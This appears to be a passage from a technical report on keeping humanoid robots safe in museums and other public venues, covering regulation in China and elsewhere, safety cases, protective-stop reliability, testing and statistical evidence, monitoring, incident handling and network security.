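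In an ordinary museum, the strongest pressure to keep robots safe comes from private lawsuits under state law. A visitor can sue the manufacturer over a defective design and the museum over careless supervision. Complying with UL 3300 helps the defence but rarely decides the case.

### China

China has moved faster than the EU or the United States on rules specifically for humanoids, partly because it has more humanoids. By July 2026 it had developed more than 400 models, over half the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), which cites the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

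Under Chinese law, national standards are either recommended or mandatory. Recommended standards are voluntary, but mandatory ones work like laws because nobody may make, sell or import a product that breaks them.

MIIT set up a committee for humanoid standards in December 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the committee presented its first major result, a national standard system. humanoid.guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System*, an article on a trade site, describes six parts that cover the whole industry and the full life of a robot. The system is a plan for organising future standards, so a manufacturer cannot comply with the system itself. In August, MIIT published a draft guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ones for grading robots' abilities, giving each robot an identity, and governing safety and ethics.

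Industry has a strong influence on this work. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, two large humanoid makers, among the committee's deputy chairs. Manufacturers commonly sit on standards committees because they know the machines. But requiring solid barriers or torque limits could reduce demand for robot shows, so it matters who represents spectators on the committee.

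#### Nine mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. Its *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start developing them. The standards are still to be drafted, so their requirements may change, and binding rules are probably more than a year away.

Besides ethics, the standards would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard, which would be the first mandatory one of its kind in the country. Xinhua lists what it is to require:

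- The robot must keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- One press must turn off its emotional mode, and it must not encourage users to become emotionally dependent.
- The user must actively confirm before any intimate physical contact.
- Each robot must carry a unique code that nobody can alter.
- The robot must encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set periods, and protect people automatically in private settings.
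- Whoever scraps the robot must destroy its data for good.

The rules on emotion switches and consent to intimate contact suit a companion robot at home better than one in a museum. The owner can press the emotion switch at home, but in public it has to be clear whether visitors or staff control it. Consent to contact is harder to handle, because a six-year-old may agree to a hug without understanding that the robot's arms could trap them. Xinhua's summary also does not specify whether a handshake counts as intimate. To protect children at shows, the rules would have to require an adult's consent and a robot that lets go when someone pulls away.

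The unalterable code would make it easier to establish which machine caused an injury, who made it and who was operating it. Beijing already has a platform that can give each humanoid an identity from manufacture to recycling, which the city government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) announced in June. But the code would not show why a robot kicked a child, so the planned standard on data recording may matter more to injured people, if it also gives them access to the record.

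The science ministry issued separate guidelines on 30 November, covering the research and development of intelligent robots in general. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry a prominent marker and must not imitate human identity in a way that could mislead people. Developers should let a person interrupt the robot or take over control. For robots aimed at children, the elderly and people with disabilities, they should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. Both documents address false beliefs that a human shape can encourage, mainly that the robot has feelings, but neither summary mentions the belief that a robot with eyes will notice a toddler and stop.

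#### Permits for robot shows

Beijing has gone furthest in regulating robot shows. Its rules for commercial performances were written for human performers, so companies did not know what to apply for and officials had no basis for approving robot shows. In August 2026 the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area issued trial permits to three companies under "sandbox approval", which lets a new product operate within set limits even if it does not fit existing standards.

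One of the three companies has a lifelike robot that dances and interacts with the audience, another has a band of four full-size walking humanoids that play real instruments, and the third has Unitree G1 robots that dance in formation. The G1 is probably the model that kicked a boy in Xinjiang. According to the development area, its monitoring system started with seven robots, 14 safety officers and 16 remote cameras. The system shows officials each robot's position, live video and operating data, and warns them of anything abnormal.

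Before issuing a permit, officials check who is responsible, how the company protects information, what the robot will express, whether trained safety officers will be present, and what the company's long-term plans are. Even with a permit, the company must register each performance and submit its plan and content for review, according to People's Daily. Beijing News reports that fixed venues will have electronic fences to keep the robots inside the performance area.

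These conditions address several failures seen at earlier shows, above all the lack of a trained attendant. But an electronic fence restricts only the robot's movement, so it would not have stopped the children in Linyi who climbed over the tape, and it cannot stop a robot that is already falling. The conditions that officials have described do not include a minimum distance to the audience, a solid barrier or a test of how the robot falls. The permits cover only commercial performances in one district, so a humanoid that greets customers in a shopping mall elsewhere needs no such permit.

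Outside the trial, general liability law applies. China's Civil Code makes operators of public places and organisers of mass events liable if they fail in their duty to keep people safe. Courts can hold a venue responsible without any rule made for robots, as when the Chaozhou restaurant whose delivery robot cut a child had to pay half the damages.

### A fixed bust under these rules

Existing standards and laws cover the physical safety of a desktop robot bust fairly well. In the EU, the bust is machinery if its neck moves, and general standards on gaps and guards apply. UL 3300 covers information robots. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 fits a bust poorly because none of the three robot types it concentrates on stays in one place. The new edition has a wider category of service robots, which should suit a bust better.

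The larger gap is in the rules on what the bust tells people. Machine safety standards cover crushed fingers far more thoroughly than false information, such as invented opening hours or a wrong statement that the lift is working. In Europe, the AI Act requires little of an ordinary question-answering robot beyond making sure people know it is an AI, and data protection law governs what it records. If the bust wrongly tells a visitor that a form is due next week, it breaches no safety standard, and the visitor can at most try to claim against the operator under national law. For a building authority or a hospital, this gap may matter more than the risk of injury from the moving neck.

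### A wheeled guide under these rules

Existing rules fit the wheeled guide robot best. It is a mobile servant robot under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, a typical case for UL 3300, and autonomous mobile machinery in the EU.

Standards cover much less of a museum guide robot's work when people behave in ways that a test hall does not reproduce. No published standard establishes how the robot should get out of a ring of children, how close it may pass to someone who is afraid of it, or when it is rude to interrupt a couple in front of a painting. The requirements in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 also do not cover traffic, so if the museum sends the robot across the street to meet a school class, the operator has to find out what local road law allows.

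### A walking robot under these rules

A two-legged robot receptionist poses the greatest physical risk but is covered by the weakest standards. ISO 25785-1 addresses its main hazard, losing balance, but excludes public places. ISO 13482 covers public places and treats instability as a hazard, but its 2014 edition predates the mass production of humanoids. It offers no recognised way to show that a 70 kg machine can safely collapse near a child. UL 3300 doesn't offer one either if its tests do not include a fall.

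In the EU, the manufacturer must still meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on stability, power failure and emergency stops, but no harmonised standard covers this hazard, so there is no presumption of conformity. An inspector and a manufacturer can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same robot is safe enough. US federal law does not require any agency to decide whether the robot is safe enough before it starts work. China's mandatory standard on mechanical safety may eventually settle this, but for now only the Beijing trial lets officials refuse a particular show.

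An operator should not accept a CE mark or a list of standards as sufficient evidence that a robot is safe if it falls. The supplier has to explain what would happen to people nearby if that robot's legs stopped working in the hall where it will be used.

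## Building and testing the case for public use

To show that a particular robot is safe enough in a particular hall, the operator and supplier have to build their own argument, which engineers call a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a specific use in a specific place.

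The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and the offshore oil industry followed after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion. Regulators in these industries set goals and leave companies to show how they meet them, which suits a technology that changes faster than its rules. Humanoid makers expect a similar burden of proof, and Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* predicts that counter service will require much more evidence than warehouse work.

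### Claim, argument, evidence and conditions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot's neck cannot trap a child's finger". The evidence might be measurements of the neck gap at every head angle. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, here that a gap never wider than 4 mm keeps out even thin fingers. The conditions of use limit the claim, for example to a robot whose neck sleeve is undamaged.

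*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds on a method by Tim Kelly. The person writing the case states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a way to support it, writes down the assumptions and splits the claim into smaller ones, repeating these steps until evidence supports each small claim directly. Hawkins adds a step after every round to look for reasons the claim might be wrong. A reason may contradict the claim, for example if a finger got stuck in the same robot model elsewhere. It may also show that the evidence does not support the claim, for example if the supplier measured the gap and later changed how far the head can turn.

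Hawkins also separates arguments about the hazard from those about the quality of the evidence, such as the gauge's calibration, and those about what staff must do, such as checking the sleeve every morning. Mixing them makes documents long and the main danger hard to find.

### A wheeled receptionist in a museum lobby

Suppose a museum wants to put a wheeled humanoid, 1.6 m tall and weighing 60 kg, in its lobby. The top claim could be: "The robot, running software version 4.2, is acceptably safe for greeting visitors and answering their questions in the east lobby during opening hours." The claim holds only under these conditions:

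- The robot stays on a level area of 4 by 6 m, away from stairs, and drives no faster than 0.3 m/s.
- It offers no handshakes or hugs, and keeps its arms at its sides while anyone is within 1.5 m.
- No more than 40 people are in the lobby.
- A trained attendant can see the robot.

Staff must be able to check every condition, so a limit of 40 people works only if somebody counts them. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an expert panel, recommends starting from the intended use and setting such limits early.

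"Acceptably safe" needs a definition too. In Hawkins's worked example, an insulin pump is acceptably safe only if every risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The museum could also require that no foreseeable contact cause more than brief, slight pain. It would then have six smaller claims to support.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: no moving part can trap or injure a visitor | Measured forces and gaps; a reliable speed limit and protective stop | No contact limits exist for children |
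| Tipping: the robot stays upright when people push it or hang on it | Push and hanging tests on the lobby floor | Several children at once; worn wheels |
| Information: no wrong answer leads to injury or serious loss | Staff-checked answers on exits, step-free routes and allergens; test questions in every language offered | Wordings nobody tried |
| Distress: people can easily avoid the robot, and few find it frightening | Observation, interviews, complaints | Frightened visitors who leave without saying so |
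| Data: the robot stores no faces and sends none elsewhere | Inspection of its memory and network traffic | Copies in the supplier's support tools |
| Operation: staff keep to the conditions and can free a trapped visitor | Training records, timed drills, unannounced checks | Busy days and new staff |

A test of the tipping claim can miss a hazard if the load is too small. If the 60 kg robot's wheels are 50 cm apart and its weight is centred, gravity resists tipping with a moment of 60 × 9.81 × 0.25 ≈ 147 N·m. A 25 kg child who pulls an arm out sideways and hangs from the hand, 0.6 m from the robot's axis, is 0.35 m outside the wheels and exerts a tipping moment of about 86 N·m, so the robot would pass a test with one child's weight. Two such children exert 172 N·m and tip the robot, unless its shoulder gives way first.

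Habli and colleagues divide the case for an AI system into layers covering ethics, the whole system, models trained for one purpose (such as the face detector), and general-purpose models (such as the language model). *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) applies this structure to factory vehicles and humanoids. The ethics layer exposes conflicts between claims, such as between deleting data and keeping a record of injuries.

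Published research supports the six claims unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review from the University of Szeged, selected 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 out of 3,973 database records. The largest share covered physical safety, followed by ethical and social questions. Fewer covered cybersecurity and software, or standards. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, and it left out papers in other languages and unpublished company research. Still, the imbalance suggests that a museum will find the most published evidence on contact and tipping, and will have to produce much of the other evidence itself.

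### How reliable a protective stop has to be

The contact claim depends on safety functions, the parts of the control system whose failure could directly raise the risk of injury. These include stopping, speed control, sensing the surroundings, stability and force control, according to the contents list of ISO 13482 published by the Finnish standards body SFS. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, rates these functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). The table converts ISO's limits for these levels into years for a robot that runs 2,400 hours a year.

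| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 4 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 42 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 140 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 420 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 4,200 years |

A dangerous failure is one that would stop the safety function from working when needed. It injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment. A fleet of 1,000 robots at the worst permitted rate for level c would have about seven such failures a year, although the rate for each robot is tiny.

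The standard's risk graph sets the required level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people face the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. An arm that could knock out a child's teeth could cause irreversible injury, and visitors are near it all day, so the graph requires level d if they could dodge it and level e if they hardly could. An arm too light and weak to cause more than a bruise needs only level b or c, which makes its electronics easier to certify. ISO 13482 has its own clause on required performance, so a manufacturer should start there. ISO's guidelines on applying that standard contain worked examples for high-risk and low-risk servant robots.

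The rating depends on how often components fail, whether a second channel takes over, how many of its own faults the system detects, and whether one cause could disable both channels. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites a Siemens emergency stop that reaches level e. It has about 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, with 0.9 from the sensing part, 5.0 from the controller, and 1.45 from the two switches that cut the power. A wheeled robot can use this design because it stays upright without power.

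### Why the face tracker and language model earn no rating

This method counts component faults, but a face tracker can miss a child even when every component works. Face trackers also make far too many errors. Good detectors still miss several percent of difficult faces, whereas a level d function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. The hardware is another problem. The Szeged review describes a test in which Bodmann and colleagues bombarded a small AI chip with neutrons to imitate years of cosmic radiation. While running learned control software, the chip had an error rate up to 18 times higher than international reliability standards allow.

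A language model does not qualify for a safety rating either, since it may respond differently to the same situation. A certified laser scanner should therefore detect people, and a safety controller should limit speed and trigger the stop. The Siemens team also gave its humanoid an ordinary obstacle stop based on laser sensors, but left it out of the certified safety argument because nobody had established its reliability. An operator can likewise use face tracking without counting it in the safety argument.

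A reliable stop also has to be fast enough. The Siemens team lists the delay of each step in its stopping process, from 11 milliseconds for the light curtain to up to a second for the robot to come to rest. The team gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but the longest listed delays add up to nearly 1.3 seconds with the wireless link at its maximum. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in 1.3 seconds.

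A wheeled robot with an onboard scanner could stop much faster. If it stops within 0.5 seconds, the visitor covers 0.8 m in that time. When the robot holds a hand out 0.6 m from its axis, people must therefore stay at least 1.4 m from the axis, before any allowance for reaching past the scanner's view. A visitor at the 1.5 m mark has a margin of only 10 cm, so the museum's conditions require the robot to keep its arms down.

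### From the test bench to the lobby

Tests should start where nobody can get hurt. The museum and supplier should write down in advance which result counts as a pass, and go back a stage after any change that affects earlier results.

In a bench test, a technician drives the robot's arm into a spring, a force sensor and a pressure-indicating film placed where a body part would be. The spring imitates tissue, and its stiffness comes from the contact model. The arm must move at the highest speed the safety function permits, even if the gesture software normally moves it more slowly, because that software may malfunction. The technician then repeats the test with a sensor unplugged, a flat battery and a lost connection. For each stopping scenario, the Siemens team plans 20 to 30 trials with high-speed video. The safety distance should be based on the longest stop, because the average would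 leave some visitors too close.

Testers use dummies the size of a toddler and a 1.1 m child. They stand the dummies up, kneel them at the robot's base and roll them towards it at running speed. Some dummies should wear black, because dark cloth reflects little light back to laser scanners. Simple dummies are enough to test whether the robot detects a child and stops, but they can't measure how badly a blow would hurt or reproduce the way children grab, climb and suddenly change what they are doing.

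Software can simulate the robot and the lobby, with virtual visitors who press in from all sides or hide a child behind an adult. The Szeged review mentions such a digital copy of the humanoid robot Pepper. A simulation can run thousands of encounters overnight and find rare combinations of events, but the virtual visitors do only what the programmers thought of. Staff should also act out the worst cases while the lobby is closed.

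Trials with supervised volunteers start with adults, then include families, with the parents' consent and an independent ethics review. A researcher with a stop button stands beside the robot. Volunteers should get only the information that real visitors would get, and afterwards explain what they thought the robot could see. Researchers can use their answers to test the distress claim and identify false expectations. Because volunteers know that someone is watching, they will probably behave better than some real visitors, such as school classes.

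The museum might introduce the robot to the public in stages, first for two hours on quiet weekdays, then at weekends, and finally with school groups. The attendant records every intervention. If the attendant pulls a child away from an arm, the museum has to count this as a failure, even though nobody was hurt. Otherwise the record would show only that the robot is safe with an attendant, and the museum could not use it to justify removing the attendant.

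### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes n interactions without injuring anyone. If each carried a probability p of injury, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

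p ≈ 3 / n

Thirty thousand interactions without an injury show only that the injury rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At 200 interactions a day, the museum would reach that total in 150 days, and the result would still be compatible with an injury every 50 days. A single injury among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the museum would need 3 million interactions without an injury, which would take 50 years at 300 days a year.

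Small tests are weak evidence of reliability, even when the robot never fails. The Siemens team interrupted its humanoid's connection or controller in 12 trials, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 22 percent.

The calculation also assumes that all interactions are alike and independent. Thirty children in one school class share a teacher, a mood and a lobby, so they provide much less evidence than 30 separate visits. A clean record applies only to the software, place and kind of crowd tested. Weekday visits by adults would reveal little about a Saturday children's festival.

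Near misses are useful to track because they are more common than injuries. If the scanner stops the robot's arm because someone is too close once in every 500 interactions, the museum will see this happen every two or three days, and can notice within weeks if it becomes more frequent.

Engineering evidence can also strengthen a short safety record. Strigini (2025) proposes adding a cautious fallback claim in case the main claim is wrong. For example, engineers might be 90 percent sure that the injury rate is at most 1 in a million, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. A cautious estimate is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent doubt. After 3,000 interactions without injury, the estimate falls to about 1 in 70,000, because a rate near 1 in 1,000 would probably have caused an injury by then. The injury-free record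 alone would support only 1 in 1,000. The improvement is valid only if 90 percent is an honest estimate of the engineers' confidence.

### When the robot changes

A software update can invalidate months of evidence. Under change control, anyone who alters the robot must record the change, decide which evidence no longer applies and repeat the tests that produced it.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | What to repeat |
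|---|---|---|
| New exhibition texts | Answers on those topics | Test questions, including the fixed safety answers |
| New language model | All tests of free answers | The full question set and some volunteer trials |
| New learned movement software | Gestures, crowd behaviour, reactions of visitors | Simulation, dummies, volunteers, limited opening |
| New speed limit or stopping software | Contact forces, stopping distances | Everything from the bench onwards |
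| New floor or a ramp | Stopping and tipping | Braking, push and hanging tests |

Bench measurements remain valid after updates that don't change the safety controller. The supplier must not be able to replace an online language model without notice. A robot that learns during operation would continually need new evidence, so most museums should turn this learning off and accept new versions only after testing them.

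*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) proposes producing part of the evidence automatically from mathematical models of the software, which would make it easier to keep up to date. This could work for a speed limiter, but a frightened child's behavior is much harder to model. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls for a "living deployment argument" that developers update after incidents and changes.

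### Monitors for learned movement

Some developers let a learned model generate the robot's movements directly. Because nobody can test every movement in advance, researchers are building programs that monitor the model while it runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether successive planned movements are consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel needs only recordings of successful runs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on both successes and failures, and adds a second model that predicts from the robot's next planned actions whether it is about to fail. This could give an earlier warning than monitoring the current image alone.

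These monitors mainly check for failed tasks, so they may miss a reception robot rolling its eyes at a visitor if it carries out the movement correctly. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) lists rude gestures and dismissive body language among hazards that depend on the situation, along with handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old.

False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks would stop the robot about 29 times in an eight-hour day, and staff would soon want to switch it off. A learned monitor is better suited to slowing the robot or alerting the attendant than to serving as its protective stop. *From bits to atoms* (2026) similarly treats monitoring of AI behaviour as an additional layer, alongside reliable components and limits on contact force.

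### Staff, remote supervisors and incidents

Staff need practice more than they need a manual. They should rehearse stopping the robot, freeing a trapped finger, moving a dense crowd back and dealing with a smoking battery, and repeat the drills with new colleagues. The museum should time the drills, because the safety case's claim about contact may depend on a visitor getting free within seconds.

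A remote supervisor can help with conversations and faults, but one person can look after only a few robots. If each of five robots needs help twice an hour for three minutes, the supervisor is busy half the time, and about half the calls have to wait. A remote supervisor also cannot free a child's hand caught in a robot's elbow, so someone in the building must be able to reach the robot. The robot should stop by itself if the connection fails.

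After an injury or a near miss, staff should help the person, take the robot out of use, save its log before anyone restarts it, and inform the supplier. The log needs to include times, motor commands, the software version, scanner readings and every protective stop. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes an independent monitor to record how a robot behaved. Independence matters because the company that keeps the log may also have made the mistake.

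Sharing incident reports would help other venues. Zuo and colleagues, cited in the Szeged review, found seven recurring patterns in 303 reports of accidents involving robots, including unexpected activation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls for standardised incident reporting and analysis. A museum can already exchange near-miss reports with other customers of the same supplier.

### Network security

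Someone who takes over a robot's software can also move its arms. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, point out that humanoids inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary operating systems, networked software and remote updates they depend on. According to the Szeged review, a manipulated update could disable collision avoidance. Based on 21 studies, Oruma et al. (2022) sorted the threats to social robots in public places into cybersecurity, social, physical and public-space threats, so a case for public use that covers only hacking is too narrow.

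The robot should accept only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, and check its software whenever it starts. It should be on a separate network from the visitors' Wi-Fi, with remote access switched off until staff need it. Most importantly, no message over the network should be able to raise the speed limit or disable the scanner. Changing these settings should require a physical key at the robot. An attack could then still make the robot behave offensively or leak data, but the limits on its movement would stay in place.

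### The risk of paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, describes the faults in the aircraft's safety case. The military had outsourced its preparation to the manufacturers, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it. Around 40 percent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that led to the fire.

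The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them, often after the design is finished. She has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case.

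Defenders accept much of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the risk of such bias a credible objection, but reject the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development. Habli and his co-authors (2025) concede that companies adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Hawkins proposes looking for counterarguments at every step and bringing in independent reviewers. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but wants to rename them "risk cases" and have the users write them, briefly and in plain language.

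A museum that files a supplier's document nobody at the front desk has read has the same weakness as the Nimrod's operators. It would do better to write ten pages with the attendants and pay someone outside the project to look for mistakes. A useful check is whether the work changed anything. In the lobby example, the hanging calculation should have led the museum to ask for a wider base. With the wheels 60 cm apart instead of 50, the same two children would exert a tipping moment of 147 N·m against a resisting moment of 177 N·m, and the robot would stay upright.
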